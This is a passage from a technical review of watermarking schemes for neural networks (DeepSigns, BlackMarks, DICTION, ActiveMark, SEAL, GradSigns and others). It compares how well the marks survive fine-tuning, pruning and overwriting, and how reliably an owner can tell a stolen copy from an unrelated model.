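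The 2018 version of *DeepSigns* reports that the attacked convolutional network had an accuracy of 59.86% after 200 passes, while the 2019 version reports 78.89%. The BER is zero in both versions, but the attack leaves the copier with a useful model only at the higher accuracy.

**Pruning** up to 90% of the weights left the mark readable in the digit network. For CIFAR-10, the 2019 version gives a limit of 99%, but its comparison with Uchida's scheme gives 80% for the wide residual network. This could be because one CIFAR-10 network carried 4 bits and the other 128.

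In the comparison, Uchida's scheme is listed as surviving only 65% pruning, which was the highest rate at which Uchida and colleagues found no errors. A verifier who tolerated an error rate of even 1% would have accepted the mark at 80% pruning in both schemes.

DeepSigns has its largest reported advantage over Uchida's scheme in resisting **overwriting**. The attacker knew the marked layer but not the key, and embedded a second mark with a different matrix, bits and trigger images. The original mark still had a BER of zero. For Uchida's scheme, the 2019 paper repeats the error rates of 31% to 53% that Nagai and colleagues measured in their smallest layer.

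That comparison is not entirely direct. The paper arranges the results by the length of the attacker's mark divided by the number of weights or activations, with ratios of 1, 2, 3 and 4. But for Nagai and colleagues' second marks, the ratios to the number of averaged weights were only about 0.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6. The original marks also differed in length, at 256 bits for Uchida's scheme and 128 for DeepSigns. A larger layer would have made Uchida's mark much harder to overwrite.

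The choice of classes may also have helped. If the attacker's new trigger images came from other classes, the second mark went mainly into other averages and was less likely to disturb the owner's. An attacker who knew this could overwrite all ten classes, which would be a harder test.

### Capacity and larger networks

DeepSigns embedded marks of 64 to 128 bits in a layer, whereas Uchida's scheme held 1,024 in its smallest layer. Beyond the limits in the table, the network's accuracy fell and the BER rose. Rouhani and colleagues had criticised Uchida's scheme for its limited capacity and expected activations to hold more bits than weights, arguing that activations, which change with the input, are more flexible.

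The number of sign requirements cannot explain so low a limit, since the marked layer in the two smaller networks has 512 neurons. A more likely reason is that the second-to-last layer feeds directly into the network's output, so its average activations must keep the classes apart as well as carry the bits. In the 2018 version, Rouhani and colleagues suggest widening the layer if a long mark reduces accuracy, but they did not do so in their experiments.

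They also concluded that capacity is not a problem as long as the mark holds the information the owner needs. But the two networks that carried 4 bits used only a small fraction of their capacity in the robustness tests. A short mark is easier to protect, because training can push a few projections far from zero without balancing them against many others. Bellafqira and Coatrieux later embedded a 256-bit DeepSigns mark in the same kinds of network, and it did not survive fine-tuning.

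The original tests did not put a hidden-layer mark in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Lukas and colleagues tried this in an independent survey. On CIFAR-10, they reproduced the published result with 10 bits in each of the ten class averages. On ImageNet, training became unstable whenever they marked more than one class. Accuracy dropped over time and the watermark loss did not settle, even after a long search for better settings.

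DeepSigns worked when all 100 bits were written into the average activations of a single class and training alternated between ordinary and watermark batches. The network trained on two batches of ordinary data without the watermark losses, then on one batch from the chosen class with them. The watermark still lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the other ten schemes in the survey.

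Rouhani and colleagues also extended the method from pictures to sequences by marking a recurrent network that judges whether a film review is positive. They put 4 bits, again a very short mark, into the output of its 100-neuron recurrent layer and reported that the mark survived the same three attacks.

### What four matching bits prove

By the coin-flip calculation, an innocent network matches all of a 4-bit mark with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. Among 100 innocent networks, about six would appear to be stolen. If the owner marks two classes with 4 bits each, the probability of a full match falls to 1 in 256. To get below the 0.3% that Aramoon and colleagues require, the owner needs a perfect match on at least 9 bits. An innocent network would match all of a 128-bit mark with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹.

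An innocent model matches by accident if it gives the right bits when the verifier applies the accuser's key to it, and for 4 bits this will happen fairly often. The 2018 version of *DeepSigns* argues that an accidental match is very unlikely because two honest owners would need the same starting weights, matrix, bits and trigger images to end up with the same mark. This is the wrong comparison because an innocent model can match without containing the same mark.

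The 2018 tests also did not measure how often false matches occur. For networks of the same design, the paper treats the question of false matches as equivalent to fine-tuning and points to those results. But a fine-tuned copy descends from the marked model, so reading the mark in it shows that the owner can detect a stolen copy, not that the owner will avoid a false match with an unrelated network.

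Lukas and colleagues tested unmarked networks with 100 random keys of 100 bits each to find the share of matching bits that such a network would exceed only 5% of the time. For DeepSigns, this threshold was 58.5% on ImageNet, almost exactly what 100 coin flips would give, and 52.5% on CIFAR-10. The coin-flip calculation therefore does not understate the risk of a false match here, but an owner who accuses someone of theft would want a much stricter limit than 5%.

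The short marks are still useful evidence about robustness. If fine-tuning had made the four bits random, all of them would almost never have been read correctly in ten independent runs. The results show that the mark survived in the small networks, but finding those four bits in an unknown model would tell a verifier little about where the model came from.

### Reading through the network's answers

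Rouhani and colleagues designed a second, black-box watermark in the output layer for cases where a thief offers the model only as an online service. The output also depends on the input, so it is a dynamic carrier too. But it must remain correct for ordinary images, so the owner has less freedom to change it than to change a hidden layer's activations.

DeepSigns therefore uses images that no customer is likely to send. The owner generates random images, keeps those whose hidden activations fall in regions where few training images' activations fall, and assigns each a random class as its label. The owner then fine-tunes the network on a mixture of these images and ordinary data until it predicts almost all the random labels. The key contains only images to which the marked network gives the assigned label and the original network does not. To have enough left, the owner starts with 20 times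 as many images as the key needs.

The verifier counts how many answers differ from the labels. This is a one-bit mark, because the only result is whether the mark is present. The threshold again comes from the binomial formula. For 20 images and ten classes, Rouhani and colleagues accept fewer than 13 mismatches, which means at least eight correct answers. An unmarked network gets that many right about 0.04% of the time. Here they did test unmarked models, six for each marked network, and found no false matches.

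The tolerance for mismatches was necessary. After overwriting, the networks gave 8 to 11 wrong answers out of 20 on average, so about half of the mark was gone, but it still passed. The mark also reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, where only this kind of mark was tested, accuracy fell from 74.72% to 74.21%. Pruning had more effect in the 2018 version, where the output mark tolerated the removal of 60% of the weights on digits and only 35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% and 99% for the hidden-layer mark.

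In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this output mark and ten others that a verifier reads through queries. Each scheme failed against at least two existing attacks. All 11 were vulnerable to evasion, in which the copier's service tries to recognise the secret images and avoid giving the expected answers. They were also all vulnerable to a copier who adds a new mark to claim the model. The original DeepSigns tests had not covered evasion.

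*BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) extended the idea from one bit to a string of bits. The owner averages the network's output activations for each class and sorts the classes into two groups by similarity. An answer from one group counts as a 0 and an answer from the other as a 1, so each secret image carries one bit.

Suppose cats belong to the 0 group and trucks to the 1 group. To write a 0, the owner creates an adversarial example by altering the pixels of a cat picture until the original network classifies it as a truck. The owner then fine-tunes the network to classify the picture as a cat, with an extra penalty for predictions in the wrong group. After fine-tuning, the predicted class gives a 0 instead of the 1 it gives on the original network.

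Chen and colleagues embedded 20, 30 and 50 bits in networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The mark had a bit error rate of zero after fine-tuning and overwriting. It also survived pruning of 80% to 95% of the weights, depending on the network.

The weakness is that an unmarked network may also classify the altered picture correctly as a cat, and so output the owner's bit. Chen and colleagues tried to remove such pictures by keeping only those that the original network and three fine-tuned versions of it misclassified. But these four networks are closely related, and a network of a different design may correctly classify a picture that all four get wrong.

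Chen and colleagues read the marks in six unmarked networks for each dataset, using all three mark lengths, and the BER was below 50% in 47 of the 54 readings. In six readings, the unmarked network was only one bit away from a perfect match, including one on ImageNet that gave 49 of the 50 bits. They count this as a success because they accept only a BER of zero, but they also note that an attacker then needs to change just one bit to defeat the owner's claim.

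A verifier who tolerates errors must set a high threshold for matching bits. With 100-bit keys, Lukas and colleagues found that BlackMarks needed about 62% of the bits to match on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNet to keep false matches at 5%. If bits matched at random, 58% would be enough. The extra matches come from ordinary image recognition, so a formula that assumes random matches would greatly overstate the strength of the owner's evidence.

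## Activation marks read by a trained network: DICTION and ActiveMark

DeepSigns extracts its watermark bits by multiplying average activations by a fixed secret matrix, so only the model can adapt during embedding. For DICTION, published as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2025, Bellafqira and Coatrieux replaced the matrix with a small extractor network, as in RIGA, and trained it together with the model. DICTION's triggers are images of random noise instead of photographs from the training data.

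### Training the model and the extractor together

The owner copies a finished network and embeds the mark in the copy, while the original stays frozen. In each training round, the owner generates noise images whose pixel values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both networks process these images up to the chosen layer. The extractor, which had one hidden layer of 256 neurons in the experiments, then turns the activations into one number between 0 and 1 for each bit.

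Two losses drive the training:

E_extractor = λ·[d(Proj(a_marked), b) + d(Proj(a_original), b_r)]

E_model = E₀ + λ·d(Proj(a_marked), b)

Here a_marked and a_original are the activations of the marked and original networks, b is the owner's string, b_r is a random string, and d is the same yes-or-no loss that Uchida's scheme uses. The first loss updates only the extractor, and the second updates only the marked model. Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare this to a generative adversarial network, although here the extractor and the marked model are both trained so that the owner's bits can be extracted from the marked model.

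Suppose that for one bit the owner wants a 1 and the random string has a 0. The extractor outputs 0.7 for the marked model and 0.6 for the original, which gives losses of 0.36 and 0.92. Updating the extractor lowers the total loss of 1.27. Updating the model can lower only the 0.36, by changing the activations, and E₀ limits changes that would hurt the task.

As in RIGA, the random string keeps the extractor from ignoring its input and always outputting the owner's bits. DICTION takes much less computation than RIGA because it has no detector, so it doesn't need 500 unmarked networks to train one. Training ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, took 49 minutes, and marking it took less than six.

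To read the mark, the verifier runs fresh noise images through the suspect model, averages the extractor's outputs and rounds each average to 0 or 1.

### Why noise makes a convenient trigger

The activations of a DeepSigns trigger photograph must give the right bits, but they must also resemble those of other photographs in the same class, or the network will misclassify the photograph. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that fine-tuning can pull the trigger activations back towards the rest of the class and erase the mark. Noise images belong to no class, so the task loss does not directly constrain their activations.

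The supply of noise is also unlimited. A model trained on new images in every round can't satisfy the embedding loss by memorising a few hundred of them, so it has to respond correctly to noise in general. The verifier can average over as many images as necessary, and the owner stores only a mean and a standard deviation instead of the images.

Using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 reduces secrecy, because it is the first distribution a copier would try. DICTION lets the owner secretly select and reorder the activations, but the experiments used all of them in their natural order. Secrecy therefore depended almost entirely on the extractor, much as it depends on the matrix when DeepSigns uses class averages.

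### The 256-bit comparison with DeepSigns

Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded 256 bits in the second-to-last layer of four networks, using DICTION and their own implementation of DeepSigns. Three of the networks resembled those in the original DeepSigns tests, and the fourth was LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits.

DICTION reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 convolutional network from 87.17% to 85.65%, a larger loss than the 0.5% limit given in the paper's abstract. In the other three networks, it lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points or less. DeepSigns lowered it by 2 points in the convolutional network and by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the others.

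DICTION's bit error rate (BER) was zero in every network after fine-tuning and overwriting. The table gives DeepSigns' BER after 50 and 100 passes of fine-tuning, and after overwriting with a second mark of 256 or 512 bits.

| Network | Fine-tuning, 50 passes | Fine-tuning, 100 passes | Overwriting, 256 bits | Overwriting, 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, digits | 9.8% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 27.7% |
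| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 14.1% | 16.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| LeNet, digits | 34.0% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

The attacker had the training data and knew the marked layer. DICTION also tolerated the pruning of 90% to 95% of the weights.

These results look very different from the zero error rates that Rouhani and colleagues reported for DeepSigns, partly because the mark was longer. The original tests used 4 bits in the two smaller networks and 128 in the third. LeNet's marked layer has only 64 neurons, so putting 128 bits in each of two class averages reaches the limit of about two sign requirements per adjustable number, which leaves almost no slack for later changes.

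The fine-tuning was also harsher. Bellafqira and Coatrieux multiplied the low learning rate from the end of training by ten for the first 20 passes, then reduced it again.

The designers of a competing scheme wrote the DeepSigns code, and its results depended heavily on the settings. In the 2022 preprint, Bellafqira and Coatrieux reported that DeepSigns had bit error rates (BER) of 21% to 55% after fine-tuning and 9% to 48% after overwriting. For the plain digit network, the BER after 50 passes of fine-tuning fell from 52.7% in the preprint to 9.8% in the published version. For ResNet-18, the BER after overwriting with 256 bits rose from 9.4% to 39.1%. The preprint mostly gave the two DeepSigns losses a weight of 1, while the published version used 0.01, the value in the original DeepSigns paper. Other details may have changed too, but because the error rate can vary this much, someone with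 no stake in the result should repeat the comparison.

### When a damaged mark is still evidence

DeepSigns requires a bit error rate (BER) of zero, so its mark failed in all four networks after 100 passes of fine-tuning. But a verifier who counts matching bits would still accept all four marks. Under the 0.3% limit on chance matches that Aramoon and colleagues use, a 256-bit mark needs about 151 correct bits, which allows a BER of up to 41%. Even LeNet's BER of 34% leaves 169 correct bits, and coin flips would match that many less than once in a million attempts.

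By this standard, the DeepSigns mark survived fine-tuning in every network and overwriting with 256 bits in every network except LeNet. Overwriting with 512 bits destroyed it in every network except the plain digit network. DICTION still did better, but the gap is narrower than it looks from the error rates.

DICTION's own zeros are harder to interpret, because the coin-flip calculation doesn't apply to an extractor trained to output the owner's bits. The extractor is trained on only two networks, the marked model and the original, so it could learn one feature that separates them and output all of b or all of b_r depending on that feature. The 256 bits would then be right or wrong together, and would carry no more evidence than a single bit.

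It is therefore crucial to know what the extractor outputs for a third, unrelated network. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that the random string prevents false matches, but they don't report testing the extractor on unrelated networks. An extractor that output the mark for every network except the original would also score zero errors after every attack. Running the extractor on a few dozen independently trained networks of the same design would show whether it finds the mark where there is none.

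The comparison also included ResEncrypt, a static scheme that uses a trained network to expand averaged weights before reading them. Overwriting caused no errors in the ResEncrypt mark in either CIFAR-10 network, where DeepSigns had error rates of 37% to 44%. But overwriting erased the ResEncrypt mark in the plain digit network, where DeepSigns did better, so the choice between weights and activations does not explain the results.

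### Looking for the mark in hundreds of LeNets

Bellafqira and Coatrieux also ran a property inference attack on DICTION. They trained a classifier on 700 marked and 700 unmarked LeNets and tested it on another 100 of each. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and how to extract the activations, but did not have the extractors. The classifier reached only 60% accuracy on the networks it had trained on and about 50% on the new ones, which is no better than guessing.

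This fits the way DICTION works, since each owner's extractor can recognise its own model, but the marked networks all had different keys and the classifier had to find a pattern common to all of them. Simple statistics also showed little change. In the plain digit network, the marked layer's activations averaged 1.42 both before and after DICTION, while DeepSigns moved the average to −0.01. In ResNet-18, however, the standard deviation of the activations rose from 0.02 to 0.04 after DICTION.

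The result would be stronger with a control. A classifier that reaches only 60% accuracy on its own training examples has barely learned anything, perhaps because there was nothing to find or because the classifier was poor. Running it on DeepSigns, which Wang and Kerschbaum detected with more than 90% accuracy, would have distinguished these explanations.

### ActiveMark: sending a message through a foundation model

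Vision foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 turn an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which other people use for their own tasks. One customer may fine-tune the model to sort products and another to outline food on a plate, so the owner needs a watermark that survives a change of task. In *ACTIVEMARK*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) propose putting the watermark where the model's activations are unusually large.

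CLIP and DINOv2 are both transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In the later blocks, a few activations are far larger than the rest, often at the same positions for different images. Because these activations strongly influence the following blocks, Chistyakova and Pautov expected a mark to work best in the block where the large activations first appear. To find that block, they ran 100 photographs through each model and averaged the five largest activations in every block. The averages jumped at block 12 of CLIP and block 18 of DINOv2.

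The owner gives each of 1,000 photographs its own random 32-bit message. At the chosen block, a small encoder network takes one channel of the photograph's activations along with the message, and produces a replacement for that channel. The remaining blocks process the altered activations, and a small decoder network recovers the message from the final embedding. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the remaining blocks to minimise

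‖q − q̃‖₂ + λ·‖m − m′‖₁

where q and q̃ are the embeddings from the original and marked models, m is the message, and m′ is what the decoder recovers. The first term keeps the model useful to customers, and the second makes the message readable.

A test on CLIP partly supported the choice of block. When Chistyakova and Pautov used block 1, 2, 10 or 11, the decoder never recovered a complete message. At block 12 it recovered 94% of the messages without an error, and after fine-tuning for segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, 98% of the messages still had at most four wrong bits. But at block 14 it recovered only 48% without an error before fine-tuning, and at block 24 it recovered none, so large activations do not by themselves make a block suitable.

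The main tests on DINOv2 measured the share of photographs whose message came back with few enough errors:

| Change to the marked model | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for classification, three set-ups | 84%, 99.8% and 100% |
| Fine-tuning for segmentation | 99% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 100% |
| Pruning 40% of the weights | 49.5% |

Two unrelated models, CLIP and a variant of DINOv2, had detection rates of zero. If the verifier allows five wrong bits out of 32, about one random message in 18,000 passes. Even a modest detection rate across 1,000 photographs would therefore be unlikely to occur by chance.

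Chistyakova and Pautov derive much stricter limits. They expect a copy of the marked model to pass on at least 750 of the 1,000 photographs, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and an unrelated model to pass on at most 600, with a one-in-10,000 chance of error. A copy with 40% of its weights pruned would pass on fewer than 750. The calculation also treats the photographs as independent tests, although all 1,000 readings come from the same network and damage to one block can affect them all.

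Unlike DICTION, ActiveMark keeps the message outside the model, and the owner's encoder supplies it each time the verifier reads it. The model's later blocks carry the message to the decoder in a form the decoder can read, while an unrelated model garbles it. The verifier must therefore be able to run the suspect model and alter its internal activations.

The choice of unrelated models therefore matters. The unmarked original would be the hardest to distinguish from the marked copy, because the two have the same early blocks and training keeps their embeddings close. The DINOv2 comparison does not include a detection rate for the original.

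### Marks in the hidden states of language models

Language models are also transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors are also called hidden states, although they differ from the memory that a recurrent network carries from step to step. Among recent schemes that write ownership marks into these vectors, SEAL has the broadest tests.

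SEAL hides each bit in a fact the model already reproduces correctly, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, the owner draws two random vectors, v₀ and v₁, at right angles to each other. To write a 1, the owner moves the hidden state for "Paris" towards v₁ while making sure the model still outputs "France". The verifier later checks whether the hidden state is closer in angle to v₀ or v₁.

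The owner doesn't need to retrain the whole model. For each fact i, an optimiser finds the change δᵢ that the hidden state needs. A formula borrowed from model editing, a technique for changing individual facts in a language model, then gives the update to a weight matrix:

Δ = (Σᵢ δᵢkᵢᵀ)(C + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

kᵢ is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes fact i, and C summarises the vectors that enter it on ordinary text. The update adds roughly δᵢ for the chosen facts and little for other text. With one neuron, one input and a C close to zero, it reduces to the earlier example's smallest sufficient change, which added 0.3 and 0.1 to the neuron's weights.

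*SEAL* reports tests on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and marks of 64 to 512 bits. The attacks were full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of small added matrices, distillation, rounding the weights to 8 bits, and merging with another model. The mean BER with access to the hidden states never exceeded 0.95%. Fine-tuning only the layers that held the mark caused no errors. The vectors and bits are random and the method uses no trained extractor, so the coin-flip calculation applies, and an unrelated model would match all 64 bits of a 64-bit mark with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴.

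The distillation and merging attacks were milder than their names suggest. In the distillation test, the attacker trained the marked model itself to imitate a teacher, so the copy started with the marked weights. In the merging test, the attacker combined 70% of the marked model with 30% of a fine-tuned version of the same model, so both models came from the marked weights.

The mark also changed scores across 15 benchmarks by an average of 2.2 percentage points with 64 bits and 5.8 with 512. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores changed by 4.5 points even with the shortest mark.

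The argument for SEAL's robustness, that a thief must keep the hidden states to keep the model's knowledge, is only partly convincing. SEAL can embed a mark because many different hidden states lead to the same answer, so a thief can also move them again and keep the answer. Fine-tuning didn't happen to do this, but the main tests don't include a thief who runs SEAL again with new vectors for many common facts.

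SEAL can also read the mark without access to the model's internals, if the service reveals the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The mark then has to influence the output, so the choice of layer matters. Before any attack, the BER was 36% with the mark in layer 5 and zero with it in layer 30.

*Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also relies on next-token probabilities. Its scheme, BiCoT, marks the text in which a model reasons step by step before answering. It pulls the hidden states of the most influential tokens, which in arithmetic are mostly digits, towards one secret direction, and keeps the others at right angles to it. The result shows only whether the mark is present. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the mark was detected every time in four unaltered models, and 94.6% of the time after the most damaging attack reported, which reduced the precision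 of the weights. SEAL was also detected every time in the paper's comparison of unaltered models. Neither method of reading works on a service that returns only text.

A third scheme chooses directions in the hidden state that matter to the model's predictions but change little when the model is compressed. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, measure both properties and avoid the most sensitive directions, where a mark would do the most harm. On five models, between 62.5% and 100% of the bits were correct after attacks. The results come in steps of 12.5%, which would fit an 8-bit mark. The lowest result would then be five correct bits of eight, and random guessing does at least that well 36% of the time. They also use a detection score that accounts for how strongly each bit reads, but it fell by more than 80% in one model after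 fine-tuning. In the model they used to test capacity, marks of at least 32 bits caused severe damage.

### Marking the training data instead

Radioactive data also shifts a network's internal features, but the owner alters the training images instead of the network. Tiny changes to the pixels move the images' features in a secret direction, and a network trained on those images picks up part of the shift. The owner can then test a suspect model for that direction. A positive test shows that the model learned from the owner's images, whereas DICTION or SEAL is meant to show that it descends from the owner's weights. If a rival stole the images and trained a new network from scratch, that network would not carry an activation mark but might carry a radioactive one. For text, Chistyakova and Pautov cite a similar finding by Sander and colleagues (2024) that training on a watermarked language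 model's output can leave a detectable trace in the new model.

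## Writing and reading marks in gradients: GradSigns and MOVE

Activation marks use numbers that a network computes between input and answer. To get a gradient, the verifier must also compare the answer with the correct one and work out how the loss would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. GradSigns, which Aramoon and colleagues presented in 2021, writes a string of bits into the gradient with respect to the input. MOVE, released a year later, marks some training images and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to look for their influence in a suspect model.

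### Two gradients of the same loss

A classifier with a single neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose it has the weights 2 and −1, and a sigmoid turns its weighted sum into p, the probability that the input belongs to class A. For an input (1, 1) that really is in class A, the sum is 1, p is 0.73 and the loss is −ln p = 0.31. The two gradients are

with respect to the input: (p − 1) × weights = −0.27 × (2, −1) = (−0.54, 0.27)

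with respect to the weights: (p − 1) × input = −0.27 × (1, 1) = (−0.27, −0.27)

The input gradient has one number for each input value, and the weight gradient has one for each weight. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while a network that classifies it may have millions of weights. Anyone who can send queries can measure the input gradient, because they choose the input, but measuring the weight gradient requires a copy of the model.

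Both gradients contain the factor p − 1, which is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right class. An average over many images therefore depends mostly on those where this probability is lower.

With one neuron, the input gradient is always parallel to the weight vector, so a mark in the gradient would be a mark in the weights. In a deep network, each image activates a different set of neurons, and the gradient depends on which neurons are active.

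### Putting the bits into an average gradient

The owner of a GradSigns mark draws N bits and keeps them secret, along with a carrier set, a matrix and a target class. The carrier set C contains the input values at which the verifier will measure the gradient. The matrix K has a row for each bit and a column for each member of C, with entries between −1 and 1. For the target class, Aramoon and colleagues used airplanes in CIFAR-10, the digit 1 in SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and one person in YTF (faces from YouTube videos).

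Let G be the input gradient at the carrier values, averaged over images of the target class. Bit j is 1 if the product of row j with G is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. To embed the bits, the owner trains the network with

E = E₀ + λ·E_bits

E_bits is Uchida's embedding loss with G in place of the averaged weights, so yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ KⱼᵢGᵢ). It takes more computation than Uchida's loss because G is already a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to each weight.

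In the one-neuron example, a key row of (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.2 × (−0.54) + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.13, which is read as a 1. The owner can turn this bit into a 0 by changing the second weight from −1 to −0.2. The product becomes −0.03, and the input stays in class A, with a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.73.

The mark tilts the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's answer switches from one class to another. The gradient at any point is at right angles to the contour of equal loss through that point, just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line on a map. In a two-class network the decision boundary is one of these contours, so turning the gradients of images close to it also turns the boundary. One reason the mark reduces accuracy only a little, according to Aramoon and colleagues, is that it reshapes just the parts of the boundary that concern the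 target class.

They used the smallest λ that embedded all the bits and the smallest carrier set that worked. Embedding 64 bits took 384 input values in CIFAR-10, 512 in SVHN and 128 in YTF, or two to eight values per bit. Uchida's scheme fits almost two bits into each value. The input gradient probably holds fewer bits per value because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and because the weights that determine it are also needed to classify the images.

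### Reading the mark with queries alone

A verifier with the model file computes G directly. Without it, the verifier can estimate G by changing one input value at a time:

Gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

L is the loss, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. The verifier knows the correct class, so the loss is −ln of the probability the service reports for it. In the one-neuron example, raising the first input value from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 0.3133 to 0.3079. Dividing the change by 0.01 gives −0.53, close to the true gradient of −0.54. Methods that estimate a gradient from function values alone are called zeroth-order methods.

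Each image takes one query as it is and one for every member of the carrier set. With s images, the total is

s × (|C| + 1)

where |C| is the size of the carrier set. Aramoon and colleagues looked for the smallest s that recovered the mark in 20 trials. Their settings for the 64-bit marks give these totals:

| Dataset | Images | Carrier values | Queries | Queries per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 384 | 19,250 | 301 |
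| SVHN | 50 | 512 | 25,650 | 401 |
| YTF | 20 | 128 | 2,580 | 40 |

Shorter marks do not always need fewer queries per bit. The 16-bit mark on SVHN uses 256 carrier values, so the same formula gives 12,850 queries, or about 800 per bit, but Aramoon and colleagues list fewer than 500 per bit for every mark on that dataset.

The GradSigns paper suggests saving queries by estimating the gradient along random directions. The verifier could also use the key to save queries. The product of row j with G is the slope of the loss in the direction of that row, so the verifier could measure it directly by changing all the carrier values at once, in proportion to the row. This takes one query per bit instead of one per carrier value, which reduces the CIFAR-10 total to 50 × 65 = 3,250. The published tests measure each value separately, so they do not show how accurately this method would read the bits.

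The queries are ordinary training images with almost invisible changes. This protects the mark from a filter that Namba and Sakuma designed in 2019 to catch the strange-looking trigger images of other black-box schemes. But a service that logs queries would record hundreds of nearly identical copies of one photograph. The default step h is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small for an ordinary image file, where each colour has 256 levels about 0.004 apart. A verifier who has to send such files needs a larger step.

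### Accuracy and ordinary damage

A 64-bit mark passes the binomial test if at least 44 of its bits match, so it can lose up to 20. The table shows the results for the 64-bit marks in three of the tests.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a mark | 91.2% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy with the mark | 90.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Wrong bits after rounding weights to 8 bits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
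| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.42 | −0.60 | −1.73 |
| Wrong bits after adversarial fine-tuning | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −2.58 | −0.22 | +0.23 |

Accuracy fell by 0 to 1.1 percentage points across the three mark lengths. The unmarked CIFAR-10 accuracy comes from the network's original publication, not from a matching training run, so something other than the mark may have caused part of the difference on that dataset.

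Adversarial fine-tuning is the most relevant of these attacks because it acts on the input gradient. The copier shifts every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Five passes of this training changed at most five of the 64 bits. The verifier reads only the signs of weighted sums, so gradients can shrink a lot without changing any bits.

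In the main robustness test, the copier pruned between 0% and 90% of the weights and then fine-tuned the network for ten passes. The copier had up to 2,048 images per class for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and up to 25 per person for the faces. For CIFAR-10, that is about two-fifths of the owner's training data. Aramoon and colleagues recorded the worst reading among the attacked networks whose accuracy dropped by no more than 10%. GradSigns passed verification on all three datasets, while none of the six black-box marks in the comparison did so consistently.

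All six marks consisted of prescribed answers to secret images, and one of them was the output mark from *DeepSigns*. Aramoon and colleagues left out Uchida's scheme and the activation marks of *DeepSigns* because the verifier in those schemes has the model file, which makes the task easier. Their experiment therefore supports gradients over prescribed answers, but it cannot show whether gradients hold a mark better than weights or activations do.

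### Tampering with the service's answers

A copier who runs the model as a service can disturb the measurements without changing the network, most simply by rounding the probabilities. In the one-neuron example, a step of 0.01 raises p from 0.731 to just under 0.735. With two decimals, the service reports 0.73 both times, so the estimated gradient is zero. A step of 0.1 raises the reported probability to 0.77, and the estimate is −0.53 again. Aramoon and colleagues also found that a larger step let them read the marks in their networks, even when the service reported a single decimal.

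Adding random noise to the incoming images also failed, unless the noise was strong enough to badly damage the model's accuracy. In another attack, the service took a random amount off the highest probability and added it to the lowest, while keeping the top three classes in order. The marks passed in 50 attempts on each network, with h set to 0.1. Random disturbances tend to cancel out when the verifier averages over many images.

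This does not work if the service reports only the predicted class. The verifier then has no probability from which to compute the loss, and a small change to the input almost never changes the predicted class. This is the main practical limit on GradSigns, since a copier can hide the probabilities with little downside unless customers want them.

### Adding a false mark

Aramoon and colleagues also tried to embed a counterfeit 32-bit mark in an SVHN network that already had one. The copier trained for 80 passes, as long as the owner had, and tried several values of λ. With 256 images per class, 57% of the counterfeit bits were correct, hardly more than chance. This rose to 68% with 2,048 images per class, still below the 78% needed for verification. With 4,096 per class, or about 40,000 images, every bit was correct and the network's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

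Researchers usually assume that a copier with that much data would have no need to steal the model. But Aramoon and colleagues measured only the counterfeit mark and do not report how many of the owner's bits survived the retraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second GradSigns mark overwrites the first.

As with Uchida's scheme, a forger could construct a false key without changing the model. GradSigns counters this by deriving the bits and the matrix from a hash of the owner's identity.

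The tests cover small classifiers, with images at most 40 pixels wide. Larger images would not by themselves require more queries, since the number of queries depends on the carrier set, but these results don't show how large that set would have to be. The tests also don't include distillation attacks. The input gradient has a clear advantage over activations because it is unchanged by any rewrite of the network's internals that preserves the outputs.

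### Hiding parts of the image instead of changing pixels

In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) developed EaaW, a scheme closely related to GradSigns that needs far fewer queries. They call BlackMarks the only earlier black-box scheme with more than one bit, which overlooks GradSigns. EaaW borrows from feature attribution, a set of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a network's answer.

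The owner divides one secret image into k parts, one for each bit. The verifier sends k copies to the service, each with a different part blacked out, and records the probability of the correct class for each copy. A linear regression then gives each part a weight, and the sign of that weight is the part's bit.

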